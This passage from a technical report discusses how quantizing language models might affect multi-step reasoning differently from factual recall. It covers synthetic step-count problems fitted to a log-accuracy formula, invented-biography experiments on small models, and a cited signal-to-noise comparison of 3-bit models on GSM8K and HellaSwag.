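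A second method generates problems with an adjustable number of steps, such as chains of small additions and comparisons whose numbers all appear in the prompt. Fresh problems can't be in the model's training data, and they require almost no facts. If each step fails independently, accuracy follows a simple rule:

−ln(accuracy) = s + e × number of steps

where e is roughly the error rate per step and s covers mistakes that don't depend on length, such as misreading the question. Plotting this for both versions at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps would show whether compression raises s or e. If the compressed model's line curves upwards, later steps are failing more often than earlier ones, and if it flattens, the model is probably catching some of its mistakes.

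Recall difficulty is harder to adjust because nobody knows exactly how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Lu and Zhang's invented biographies avoid this problem for small models. Researchers could give such a model problems that combine the invented facts with a chosen number of reasoning steps, and then compress the model. This would let them vary fact rarity and reasoning length independently, though only in models much smaller than the ones people use.

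Measurements inside the network don't depend on success rates. Zhou and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio of 3-bit models on web-encyclopedia text, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Because the weights and their rounding errors are the same for every task, any difference must come from the activations. GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mainly because its activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors. This is some evidence that arithmetic is more sensitive to compression for reasons other than its success rate. However, the comparison did not include a closed-book recall test, and the calibration text may have favoured ordinary prose over mathematics.
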